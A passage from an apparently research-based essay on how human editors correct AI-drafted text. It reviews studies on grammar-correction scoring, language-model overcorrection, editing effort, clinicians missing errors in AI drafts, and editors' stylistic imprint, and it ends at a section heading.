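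The pattern was much the same whatever was wrong with the sentence. Awkward sentences most need rewriting, yet 82% of them received a minimal edit and only 38% a fluency edit. Of the corrected versions, 23% were still awkward, 10% had a grammatical error and 4% had a spelling or capitalisation error.

The instructions explain some of this. Workers had to make each sentence sound natural to a native speaker, but they also read, in the same paragraph, that their edits "must be conservative" and should keep the original words and structure as far as possible. A worker who fixed the spelling and left the awkwardness could fairly claim to have followed the instructions. Effort also seems to have mattered. Workers rated how easy each sentence was to correct, and these ratings tended to fall as edit distance rose (a correlation of −0.37). *JFLEG* can't show how much each cause contributed, because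 nobody corrected the same sentences without the request to be conservative.

*YACLC* contains 331,292 grammatical corrections and 137,708 fluency corrections, which together come to 14.6 different revisions per sentence. The imbalance comes largely from the rules, which required annotators who found an error to make at least one grammatical correction and allowed only fluency corrections if they found none. *YACLC* suggests instead that an error can be fixed in many ways but that there is only one fluent way to say something. The English results contradict this, since experts agreed far less often on fluency edits than on minimal ones.

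### Why a few reference answers reward caution

Small edits can also come from the way people score corrections. The usual method compares a program's output with one or two human corrections, called references. Precision is the share of the program's changes that match a reference, and recall is the share of the reference's changes that the program makes. The standard score, F0.5, combines the two, weighting precision more heavily on the view that a wrong change harms a learner more than a missed error does.

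In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) asked how many valid corrections a sentence has. They collected many crowdworkers' corrections of 52 sentences, each at most 15 words long, and used a statistical method to estimate how many more they would have seen with more workers. They estimated an average of about 1,351 different corrections per sentence. Most are rare, but judges accepted even the rarest 78% of the time.

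One or two references cover only a small part of what a competent person might write. Choshen and Abend calculated that a perfect corrector, which always produces a valid correction and chooses among valid corrections as people do, would score only 0.42 out of 1 against two references. Two of the programs they tested scored higher. Even with twenty references, a perfect corrector would match one of them exactly only about half the time.

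This gives programs a reason to leave errors alone. Let p_detect be the probability that a suspicious phrase really is wrong, p_correct the probability that the program finds a valid correction for it, and p_coverage the probability that a valid correction appears among the references. A program that leaves the phrase unchanged is rewarded if the phrase was right after all, which has probability 1 − p_detect. A program that changes it is rewarded only if the correction is valid and also matches a reference. So leaving the phrase alone is the better choice when

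p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect.

Suppose p_detect is 0.8 and p_correct is 0.7. Leaving the phrase alone succeeds 20% of the time. If the error is a missing plural ending, which has few possible repairs, p_coverage might be 0.6. Changing it then succeeds 42% of the time, so the change is worth making. If the error is a badly chosen verb with many good replacements, p_coverage might be 0.25, and changing it succeeds only 17.5% of the time. The program scores better by leaving the verb, although it would probably have corrected it well. Scoring that penalizes wrong changes discourages editing further. If each unmatched change loses half of what a matched one gains, the expected reward for fixing the plural drops to 0.42 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.13, which is less than the 0.2 expected from leaving it alone.

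The programs of the time did correct too little. The human references had 36 sentences with six changed words, and no program had more than five. Programs came closest to the human rate on spelling, plurals and articles, and fell furthest short on verb and noun choice, as expected from the argument. To test the cause, Choshen and Abend took one program's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against the references. When they used more references, the chosen candidates contained more changes. This only simulates training on more references, so it supports the explanation but does not prove that it accounts for the whole gap.

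The problem should be worse for looser tasks. In the grammar task, 37% of the corrections people would give were ones that at least one person in ten would choose, compared with only 2% for sentence simplification. Correcting a chatbot's answer leaves even more room for choice. A developer who scores an editing model by comparing its output with a single corrected text y' will therefore reward it for fixing typos and leaving weak arguments as they are.

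### Language models change too much

Language models have the opposite fault. They learn from their training to produce probable, fluent text, and when a user asks for corrections they also rewrite sentences that were already right. This doesn't contradict Choshen and Abend, because a model not trained against a set of references hasn't been rewarded for leaving text unchanged.

In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) tried to teach models to leave correct sentences unchanged. Developers used to remove error-free sentences from the training data because earlier neural systems corrected too little. Staruch and colleagues added more of these sentences. For each pair of a faulty sentence and its correction, they created a second pair with the corrected sentence as both input and output. The table shows the results for Gemma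 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| The datasets unchanged | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| With extra error-free pairs | 71.4 | 53.4 |

In another experiment, the model first learned from sentences with errors and then from error-free sentences only. Between the lowest and highest strengths of the second stage, precision rose from 65.9% to 79.7% and recall fell from 58.2% to 24.8%. A developer can thus use the same data to train a corrector that makes few edits or one that makes many.

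Staruch and colleagues also found that the human correctors had missed errors. When the researchers used a larger model to repair the spacing in the corrected texts, it also changed something else in 6% to 8% of cases. Most of these changes, such as deleting the second "and" in "and and", were necessary, so at least about 5% of the human corrections still contained an error. When the researchers included these flawed examples in training, recall fell by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points in three models. When they included repaired versions instead, it rose by 0.7 to 0.8 points. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they all suggest that models trained on incomplete corrections correct slightly less.

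Instructions limit how much models edit, much as they do for people. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. When simply asked to fix errors, all of them changed too much. Telling them to make minimal edits and not paraphrase raised precision but reduced recall by 6 to 22 points. Putting many sentences into one prompt had a similar effect. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 at once, though its output became less fluent. With a carefully tuned prompt, the same model came within 0.4 points of the best specially trained system.

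Careful prompts do not always prevent over-correction. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) sample eight corrections of a sentence and keep only the changes that recur. The correction for a missing article tends to be the same in each sample, while stylistic rewrites vary. On web text with few errors, this method raised a Llama model's precision from 20% to 38% but lowered its recall from 62% to 33%.

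Language models also change more than people do when editing translations. Human post-editors changed about half of the segments in the dataset that Marmonier and colleagues studied, while language models given the same human drafts changed 87% to 99%. Rewriting a paragraph takes a model little more computation than copying it, but it takes a person extra work.

### When is a change worth making?

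In a simple model of how effort limits editing, an editor makes a change only if they notice the fault and the gain they expect from the repair, g, exceeds the effort it takes, c. We can measure both in the editor's time, so that g is the time they would be willing to spend on the improvement and c is the time the repair takes.

An editor who reads "made the opening of" in the retailer's summary sees at once that "opened" is better. The replacement takes five seconds and the editor thinks it is worth ten, so they make it. But suppose a longer draft argues that the retailer should close its small stores because their sales fell, although the report shows that sales fell just as much in the large ones. The editor notices that the argument fails. Fixing it properly would take 15 minutes, because they would have to go back to the figures, reach a new conclusion and rewrite three paragraphs. If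 the editor is paid by the item and thinks the improvement is worth only five minutes, they leave the argument as it is.

There is often a cheaper option. The editor could change "should close" to "could consider closing" in ten seconds and feel that this is worth a minute. Of the available repairs, an editor who follows the rule picks the one with the largest g − c, which here is the hedge. The corrected text is then slightly better than the draft and still wrong in the same way. (Learning theorists have a formal treatment of such partial improvements.)

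The gain in the rule is what the editor expects to get from the change, which may be very different from what the developer gets. A crowdworker gains little from fixing an argument that nobody will check. A doctor who will rely on a note next week has good reason to fix a wrong dose but little reason to polish the prose. Instructions also affect the editor's expected gain and effort. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* team sent back edits that went beyond the commenters' requests, so an editor who made an unrequested improvement risked having to redo the task.

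Some projects deliberately reduce annotators' effort. In *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (2024), two students corrected Italian dialogues for training language models. The guidelines were meant to save work while maintaining quality, and under them the students were to remove passages that would have taken too much effort to repair. *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation* (2023) had a similar aim and also tried to shorten the time spent on each text. This approach is sensible, but the finished data under-represents faults that are hard to fix, so training gives a model few examples of how to fix them.

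An editor has to notice a fault before the effort of fixing it matters, and small changes to the screen can affect what editors notice. In *QE4PE* (2025), some translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Among those working from English into Italian, translators with highlights edited more than twice as much as those without. The increase was similar for every kind of highlight, and the edits were not confined to the highlighted words, so translators may have taken the highlights as a sign that the text needed work as much as a guide to where. Translators in the study's other language pair did not respond in the same way.

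### An experiment on the cost of correcting

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly varied how much effort a correction took. They recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and workers had to say whether the statement was correct. ("Scope" refers to the source of the emissions, such as a company's own operations or its purchased electricity.) The researchers had written the statements themselves, without using an AI, so they knew which were wrong and why.

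Everyone checked ten tables. The design was 2 × 2 × 2, with random assignment to eight groups:

- Half of the workers who marked a figure as wrong had to enter the right one. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables. Four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one. They counted accepting a wrong figure as undercorrection and rejecting a correct one as overcorrection.

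Workers who had to enter a value corrected less than those who only had to mark errors, as the effort rule predicts. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028). In a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent, the requirement still reduced corrections and overcorrections but made no difference to accuracy. The paper's abstract mentions only that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions, which gives the impression that it made the results worse.

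The extra work plausibly made people demand more evidence before they called a figure wrong, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. The net effect on accuracy depends on the share of figures in the drafts that are wrong. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy stays the same if the overcorrection rate falls by 4/3 as much as the undercorrection rate rises. The same changes would clearly raise accuracy if only one figure in ten were wrong, and lower it if nine in ten were. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but missed errors may matter more to a developer who wants corrections in order to find a model's errors.

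The two conditions resemble error marking and editing. People who edit may therefore report fewer faults than people who only mark them, though people in an editing frame of mind can also change things that were right. Correcting an error in this experiment took very little extra effort, because anyone who had found the right figure only had to type it. Replacing a bad argument takes far more effort, so the effect could be larger for prose, which Beck and colleagues did not test. They suggest having one person look for errors and another fix them. *HelpSteer3* comes close to this by separating commenters from editors.

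Two of the other predictions failed. Workers who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no more suspicious of the next seven than workers who had seen three right ones, apart from a slight rise in overcorrection that may be due to chance. Ten tables may be too few to build trust or fatigue. The bonus did not improve accuracy either. It may have been too small or too hard to win, people may already have been doing their best, or the task may have been too difficult for many of them.

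Attitudes to AI did predict performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably corrected less, accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics rejected more right figures but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the groups might explain this, but the pattern held in the regression. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable respondents, which suggests that ordinary annotators lean towards acceptance.

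In the regression, workers who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. But the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, and workers spent almost the same time on incorrect figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds).

Workers' accuracy varied most with the kind of error. They caught 82% of invented or mistyped figures, such as those with two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or scope in the table. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place but broke one of the definitions in the instructions, although those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of workers correctly judged a figure from BlackBerry's report that was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two methods of accounting for purchased electricity.

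## Why surface faults get fixed and substantive errors stay

The workers who checked greenhouse gas figures mostly caught swapped digits but missed numbers that didn't fit the definition. To catch those, they had to read the definition, remember it and apply it to a number that looked normal.

### The steps of a correction

To correct an error, an editor has to read the passage, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and fix it. With a surface error, these steps happen almost at once, because an editor who notices a clumsy phrase usually knows a better one. But if a model output wrongly says that a retailer's sales rose, the editor has to open the report, find the right table and compare the right quarters to discover the error, even though fixing it means changing only one word.

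An error survives if any of the four steps fails, so small failure rates compound. An editor who completes each step 95% of the time fixes 81% of errors (0.95⁴ = 0.81). At 80% per step, they fix only 41%.

Hayes, Flower and colleagues described revision in a similar way in 1987, after asking writers to think aloud while they worked. *Revision* (Guislain, 1988) sets out their model in a review of the research. The model begins with the writer's idea of the task, which determines what kinds of problem they look for. When writers detect a problem, they may have only a vague sense that a passage is off, and they can ignore it, put it off, look further or rewrite the whole passage. If they diagnose the problem, they know what it is and can apply a known remedy.

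A 1983 experiment by Scardamalia and Bereiter, which Guislain also describes, suggests that detecting a fault and diagnosing it are separate skills. Ninety children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades each wrote a text. After each sentence, they chose one of eleven verdicts on it, explained their choice and picked one of six ways to respond. Their verdicts were mostly appropriate, but only the eighth graders, on average, gave appropriate reasons.

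### What writers change when they revise

Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, compared 20 first-year college students with 20 journalists, editors and academics. Each wrote three essays, rewrote each one twice and suggested revisions to an essay by an anonymous author. The students treated revision as a search for better words. They noticed repeated words but not repeated ideas, so they put in a synonym and still made the same point twice. They stopped revising when they could find no more broken rules.

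When Sommers asked student writers why they had not changed more, they typically answered that they "knew something larger was wrong" but didn't think that moving words around would help. They had detected a problem but had no way to diagnose it. The experienced writers looked for the shape of their argument and made changes at every level. An annotator in the students' position returns a smoother text with its weak argument intact, and the developer cannot tell that the annotator had doubts.

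Faigley and Witte (1981), whose work Guislain summarises, distinguished changes in wording from changes in meaning more exactly. A surface change corrects or paraphrases the text without altering its content, while a text-base change adds or removes content. The most important text-base changes are those that would alter a summary of the text. Under this scheme, all 15 of the hurried editor's word edits to the retailer's text are surface changes, while replacing "rose" with "fell" is a major change of meaning.

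Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, but when they revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more of the changes that would alter a summary of the text. This part of the study is the most similar to correcting a model's draft, because the experts were revising other people's writing.

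Time and schooling also affect what people revise. Guislain reports that in Bridwell's 1980 study of 100 high school seniors, 57% of revisions affected only single words or surface features, and that students made more high-level changes when they had more time. In a 1979 survey of 248 college freshmen, 70% had seldom or never had to revise beyond correcting errors. Annotators who learned at school that correcting means fixing surface errors may need explicit instructions to do more. These studies did not count the errors writers left uncorrected.

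### Omissions

Recognising what is absent from a text is harder than correcting what is present, because a missing fact leaves no awkward phrase or odd number to notice. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) make this point in *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes from recorded consultations. They cite evidence that such systems left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented. Inventions were more likely to be dangerous, with 44% serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions.

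Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes dictated by doctors at two American health care organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. Missing words made up 35% of the errors in the software's text, 38% after the transcriptionist's work and 41% in the signed notes, so people caught them slightly less often than other errors. One doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", which still left a complete and plausible prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put the words back.

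### When the draft reads well

In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) studied how a more natural-sounding draft affects correction. They had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial about the European Union's future into French twice. In one prompt, they asked only for a translation. In the other, they asked for varied words and sentence structures and for natural French that did not copy English phrasing.

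Twelve master's students in translation, all native speakers of French with little training in post-editing, were randomly assigned to correct one of the two drafts, six students to each. They had 110 minutes for a 594-word text and could use the internet, but not machine translation. Two experienced translators agreed on a list of errors in each draft, then each judged the students' edits separately. The table averages their judgments, and the last two rows are calculated from their counts.

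| | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Errors fixed | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Untouched errors per text | 15 | 17 |
| Success rate when students tried to fix an error | 59% | 65% |

(One student's six fixes out of 24 entered the average as 19.4% instead of 25%. With that corrected, the 15.2% becomes 15.6%.)

Students who tried to fix an error succeeded about equally often with either draft. The difference between the drafts came from errors that students did not notice or decided to leave. In one passage, the English text mentioned a war that had horrified European populations. The idiomatic draft said that the war had deeply shocked public opinion, omitting "European", and three of the six students did not restore it.

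Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students trusted the fluent text too much or that it made them less vigilant. But the two drafts did not contain the same errors. The second prompt may have removed awkward phrases that students easily find and left shifts in meaning that they would have missed anyway. The similar numbers of untouched errors, 15 and 17 per text, fit that explanation. To test this, a researcher would have to plant identical errors in a literal and an idiomatic draft.

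The sample is also very small, and the students varied widely. Students with the literal draft left between 29% and 77% of its errors untouched, and those with the idiomatic draft left between 58% and 85%. The idiomatic draft was also not clearly the worse starting point, since the finished texts based on it had about 22 faults each, compared with 27 for those based on the literal draft. These totals include failed or partial repairs and new errors that the students introduced.

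In this experiment, students with the clumsier draft dealt with more errors. That result does not support another common idea, that visible faults use up an editor's attention and leave less for meaning. It does not refute the idea either, because the judges did not separate errors of style from errors of meaning.

The drafts' vocabulary survived almost intact. Lexical variety was 0.506 in the literal draft and 0.534 in the idiomatic one, and it averaged 0.503 and 0.530 in the corrected versions. Having two drafts of the same text makes it possible to estimate λ, the share of the distance to the unanchored answer that editors cover, without knowing that answer. If both groups would have written similar texts unaided, then y* cancels out:

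y'₁ − y'₂ = (1 − λ)(y₁ − y₂).

The gap in variety shrank only from 0.028 to 0.027, so λ is about 0.04. The students closed more of the gap in sentence structure, where λ is about 0.74 on a measure that compares the grammatical trees of source and translation, but only about 0.2 on a simpler measure of word order. A French sentence that copies English grammar sounds wrong to a French speaker, but a repeated word usually does not.

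### Errors that doctors passed on to patients

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

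In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients that contained four errors in total. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

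Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited the reply but left the error in. In a training set, those edited replies would look as if a doctor had checked them.

The misspelled drug name doesn't fit neatly into either category, surface or substantive. It is a spelling mistake, but most of the physicians missed it. A reader has to know the right name to notice that a similar one is wrong.

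Doctors seem less willing to accept drafts in real use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which clinicians used only 17.5% of the drafts at first, and used 2.6% with little or no editing. In another trial, physicians kept the pleasantries but changed the substance. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* gives an example of a physician replacing a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. Clinicians in these trials could ignore the drafts, and they were writing to patients they were actually treating. But the trials measured how much clinicians edited, not how many errors they missed, so the results do not contradict the simulation.

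*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes the work a clinician must put into a poor draft from the harm done when poor material reaches the patient unedited. Edit distance measures only the clinician's work.

### Reviews that caught the errors

Of the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues followed, 63.6% initially contained at least one clinically significant error, meaning an error that could change how a reader interprets the note. The share fell to 14.7% after the transcriptionists' corrections and to 7.8% after the doctors' review. The transcriptionists' corrections account for most of the overall fall, although O'Kane and colleagues cite it in a discussion of editing by clinicians.

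Even here, substantive errors survived more often. The transcriptionists removed 95% of the errors in ordinary English and 90% of those in clinical information, so a clinical error was about twice as likely to remain. The doctors partly made up for this by reducing the number of clinically significant errors from 41 to 21, though they removed only about a quarter of the others. All these figures may slightly overstate how well the reviewers did, because the researchers consulted the transcriptionists' versions when preparing the reference transcripts.

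Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edit a language model's drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the least experienced one did not. The physicians spent a median of only 32 seconds editing each note, but they had already written up the same patients that day. The result is also very little evidence because it comes from a single invented procedure.

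The physicians' other edits mainly made the notes shorter. Evaluators who did not know which version was which rated the edited notes as more concise than the drafts (4.23 versus 3.98 out of 5), but slightly less complete (4.23 versus 4.34) and less correct (4.38 versus 4.45). The last two differences were no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each draft. The edited notes also shared more wording with the drafts than with the notes the same physicians had just written themselves.

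| Editors | What they could check against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists | The recording | Removed 91% of clinically significant errors |
| Doctors signing dictated notes | Their own knowledge of the case | Removed about half of the rest |
| Emergency physicians | The case record and their own earlier note | Five of six removed the invention |
| Primary care physicians | The patient's message | Missed two thirds of faulty drafts |
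| Translation students | The English text | Fixed 31% or 15% of errors |

Time explains little of this, since the emergency physicians spent half a minute on each note and the students had almost two hours. Expertise helped the emergency physicians but was not enough for the primary care physicians, who were fully qualified to recognise a blood clot, and access to a source was not enough for the students. The more successful editors knew the right content or could hear it, independently of the draft. For example, a transcriptionist who hears "groin mass" can catch "grown mass" without first suspecting an error.

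Speech-recognition errors are probably also easier to catch than a language model's. They often produce obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial", and a checker can settle nearly every word by listening to the recording. A language model's mistakes tend to make sense, and its answers seldom come with a complete source to check them against. The 91% is therefore better seen as what careful checking can achieve under good conditions than as a forecast for chatbot feedback.

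### Not seeing and not bothering

An editor may leave an error because they cannot tell it from a correct statement or because they need strong grounds before they act. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators, separates these causes. Suppose that each claim in a draft gives the editor some degree of suspicion. For correct claims it varies around 0, and for wrong ones around a higher value, d′. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The editor acts when the suspicion exceeds a threshold, k. Then

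share of wrong claims flagged = Φ(d′ − k),
share of right claims flagged = Φ(−k),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The sensitivity d′ describes how well the editor tells wrong claims from right ones, and k how much suspicion it takes to make them act. Here are three hypothetical editors of a draft with 20 wrong claims and 80 right ones:

| Editor | d′ | k | Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged |
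|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads quickly | 1.12 | 1.64 | 6 | 4 |
| Reads quickly but is suspicious | 1.12 | 0.60 | 14 | 22 |
| Checks the source | 2.17 | 1.64 | 14 | 4 |

The suspicious editor finds as many errors as the one who checks the source, but also challenges 22 correct claims. Telling annotators to be more critical lowers k, their threshold for challenging a claim, while giving them the relevant page of the report raises d′, their ability to tell wrong claims from correct ones.

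A miss rate alone, such as the two thirds among the primary care physicians, does not show which cause led people to miss errors. A researcher also needs to know how often the same people changed things that were right. In the greenhouse gas study, the workers who had to enter a correct figure flagged fewer of both the wrong and the right figures, which suggests mainly that they had a higher threshold for flagging.

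The translation students, by contrast, tried to fix less than half as large a share of the errors with the idiomatic draft, 24% instead of 52%, while their edits to passages without a listed error fell by only a fifth, from about 20 per text to 16. A higher threshold for editing would have reduced those other edits more than the attempts to fix errors. In the table, the quick reader flags 82% fewer right claims than the suspicious reader, but only 57% fewer wrong ones. So the students probably found the errors in the idiomatic draft harder to see, because the text was fluent or the errors were subtler. The comparison is rough, since some of the edits to other passages were real improvements.

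Some doctors plainly signed dictated notes without reading them or without bothering to correct them. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. A doctor can see these marks without checking a source, yet 16 of the 217 signed notes that Zhou and colleagues examined still contained them. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

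A high threshold can be reasonable. If p is the share of claims that are wrong, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, with β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold for the quick reader, whose d′ is 1.12, is 1.80 when 20% of claims are wrong, and the editor catches a quarter of the errors. When 2% are wrong, the best threshold rises to 4.03, and the editor catches fewer than one error in 500. As drafts improve, an editor who can't check claims easily does best to accept nearly all of them. Biro and colleagues make the related point that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

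If missing a wrong claim is 49 times as bad as flagging a correct one, and 2% of claims are wrong, the same editor should instead use a threshold of 0.56 and would catch 71% of the wrong claims. A developer who wants rare errors found therefore has to give editors a stronger incentive to find them or make checking easier.

### Ways to catch more

Making people read the source first changes how they work. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2022 comparison by Volkart and colleagues in which translation students who were free to start with the machine translation almost ignored the source text. But reading the source doesn't guarantee that an editor will notice a discrepancy.

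A stronger measure is to ask editors to write down their own answer before they see the draft. The emergency physicians in effect did this, and it may be why they spotted the invented splint so quickly. But no group edited the drafts without first writing notes, so the benefit is unproven. Writing an answer first also takes up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

Another option is to add a second independent checker, which also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. In the dictation study, two annotators searched 33 notes for errors. Both found 171, and another 158 were found by only one of them. If the first checker alone finds a errors, the second alone finds b, and both find m, then both have missed about ab/m errors, provided their misses are independent. If the 158 are split evenly, that is 79 × 79 / 171, or about 36 errors. The true number is probably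 higher, because an error that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for another. Some of the 158 may also reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, since four in five were minor changes to ordinary words.

A project can also plant known errors among ordinary drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation, and use the share that editors catch to estimate how many real errors they miss. If annotators catch 30% of planted wrong figures and find 12 real ones in a dataset, it probably contained about 40, of which 28 remain. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so a project should plant omissions and faulty arguments as well as wrong numbers. Planting errors may not make editors more alert, since an early run of wrong figures did not help the greenhouse gas workers.

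## How an editor's own style and opinions enter the corrected text

The translation students changed some passages that had no listed error, and some of these changes probably reflected a preference for one good phrase over another. A developer who trains a model on the corrected texts cannot easily tell such changes from real improvements.

### What an edit reveals about its editor

Stylistic imprint is the wording, format, tone or opinion in a corrected text that comes from the particular editor rather than the task. A scalar rating carries little of it because the annotator only picks a number. Someone who edits the retailer's summary also chooses which words to use, which fact to put first, whether to use a paragraph or a list, how formal to sound and how confidently to state each point.

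Ratings vary from person to person. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers score model-written paragraphs from 1 to 10 and then edit them. One writer's median score for the drafts was 7 and another's was 2. The researchers adjusted for this by subtracting each writer's average score and dividing by that writer's standard deviation, but no such formula can remove an editor's taste from an edited paragraph.

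An editor's imprint can be house style, personal style or opinion. House style is a convention of an organisation or profession, such as writing "12 per cent" instead of "12%". Personal style is one editor's habit, such as splitting every long sentence in two. Opinion is a judgment about the subject. An editor adds an opinion by writing that sales fell "a worrying 12%", or by moving the dividend to the first line because they think investors should care about it most. Changing "rose" to "fell" is not imprint, since anyone who checked the report would do it.

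An editor's apparent personal taste may be a convention that many writers were taught. One of the writers in the study disliked the models' frequent use of "seem to" before a verb, and explained that many writing teachers advise against it.

### What professional writers changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write 1,057 paragraphs, about three quarters of them literary fiction and the rest travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then improved them. They could rewrite or delete any stretch of text, and had to assign each change to one of seven categories. The researchers had derived these categories from 50 labels that eight writers proposed in an earlier round. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph.

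Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28% of the edits in LAMP, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. Nearly all the rest concerned overwrought prose, missing detail or inconsistent tenses. None of the categories is about facts or reasoning, so LAMP records professional taste more than error correction.

About three quarters of the edits replaced text, 18% deleted it and 8% added to it, but some writers almost always replaced while others often deleted. Excluding deletions, 70% of the edits preserved the meaning according to an automatic similarity measure, though the researchers call its cut-off fuzzy. Some of the others introduced new material. For example, one editor replaced a mention of "unsaid words that floated between" the characters with a statement that a woman had not told the others her boyfriend was black, a detail that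 nothing in the original phrase suggested.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The text they chose to edit overlapped by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to interpret without knowing how much text each writer marked, because two people who each marked half of a paragraph at random would overlap by about half. When the category of the edit also had to match, the overlap fell to 0.23, so the writers gave the same reason for only about 40% of the text they both wanted to change (0.23 / 0.57).

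All three writers objected to a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One changed it so that the numbers simply stared back. Another wrote that they were "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". The third deleted the phrase. A model trained on just one of these edits would learn to write plainly, find a livelier image or leave the image out, depending on the version.

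The edits reflected more than each editor's personal taste. Twelve of the writers later ranked versions of paragraphs they had not edited, without knowing where each version came from. They put the writer-edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited draft last 60% of the time. But no general readers took part, and the judges had the same kind of training as the editors, so the result may partly reflect the taste of creative writing programmes.

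### Agreement on where to edit and why

In *Towards Automated Document Revision*, Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) had three professional editors independently revise the titles, abstracts and introductions of 64 published papers on language technology. These texts contained few plain mistakes. In a sample of 16 papers, only 19% of the edits fixed grammar or spelling, while the rest aimed to improve qualities such as fluency, clarity and readability.

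When one editor changed a passage, another changed an overlapping passage only about a third of the time (0.32). When two or more edited the same place, their changes had the same label, such as "clarity" or "redundancy", 83% of the time. Mita and colleagues conclude that editors make similar or identical revisions once they edit the same spot, but changes with the same label can still differ in wording, as when two editors shorten a wordy sentence in different ways.

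The editors' labels matched more often than the 17% or so expected if they had picked labels at random, in the proportions found in the sample. The researchers changed some of the labels when they prepared the data, which may have raised agreement a little. These editors mostly agreed on what was wrong with a passage but differed over which passages were bad enough to change.

Much of an editor's influence may therefore come from choosing what to edit. When each text in a dataset has only one editor, the places that person happened to change look like faults and everything else looks approved. Another editor would have left about two thirds of those places alone and changed others.

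Roughly 40% of the fiction writers' labels for the reason behind an edit matched, compared with 83% of the academic editors' labels. The measures differ, so the exact gap means little, but lower agreement on fiction makes sense because academic English has firmer conventions. An overwrought metaphor in a story can reasonably be labeled a cliché, purple prose or unnecessary.

### Recognising the editor from the text

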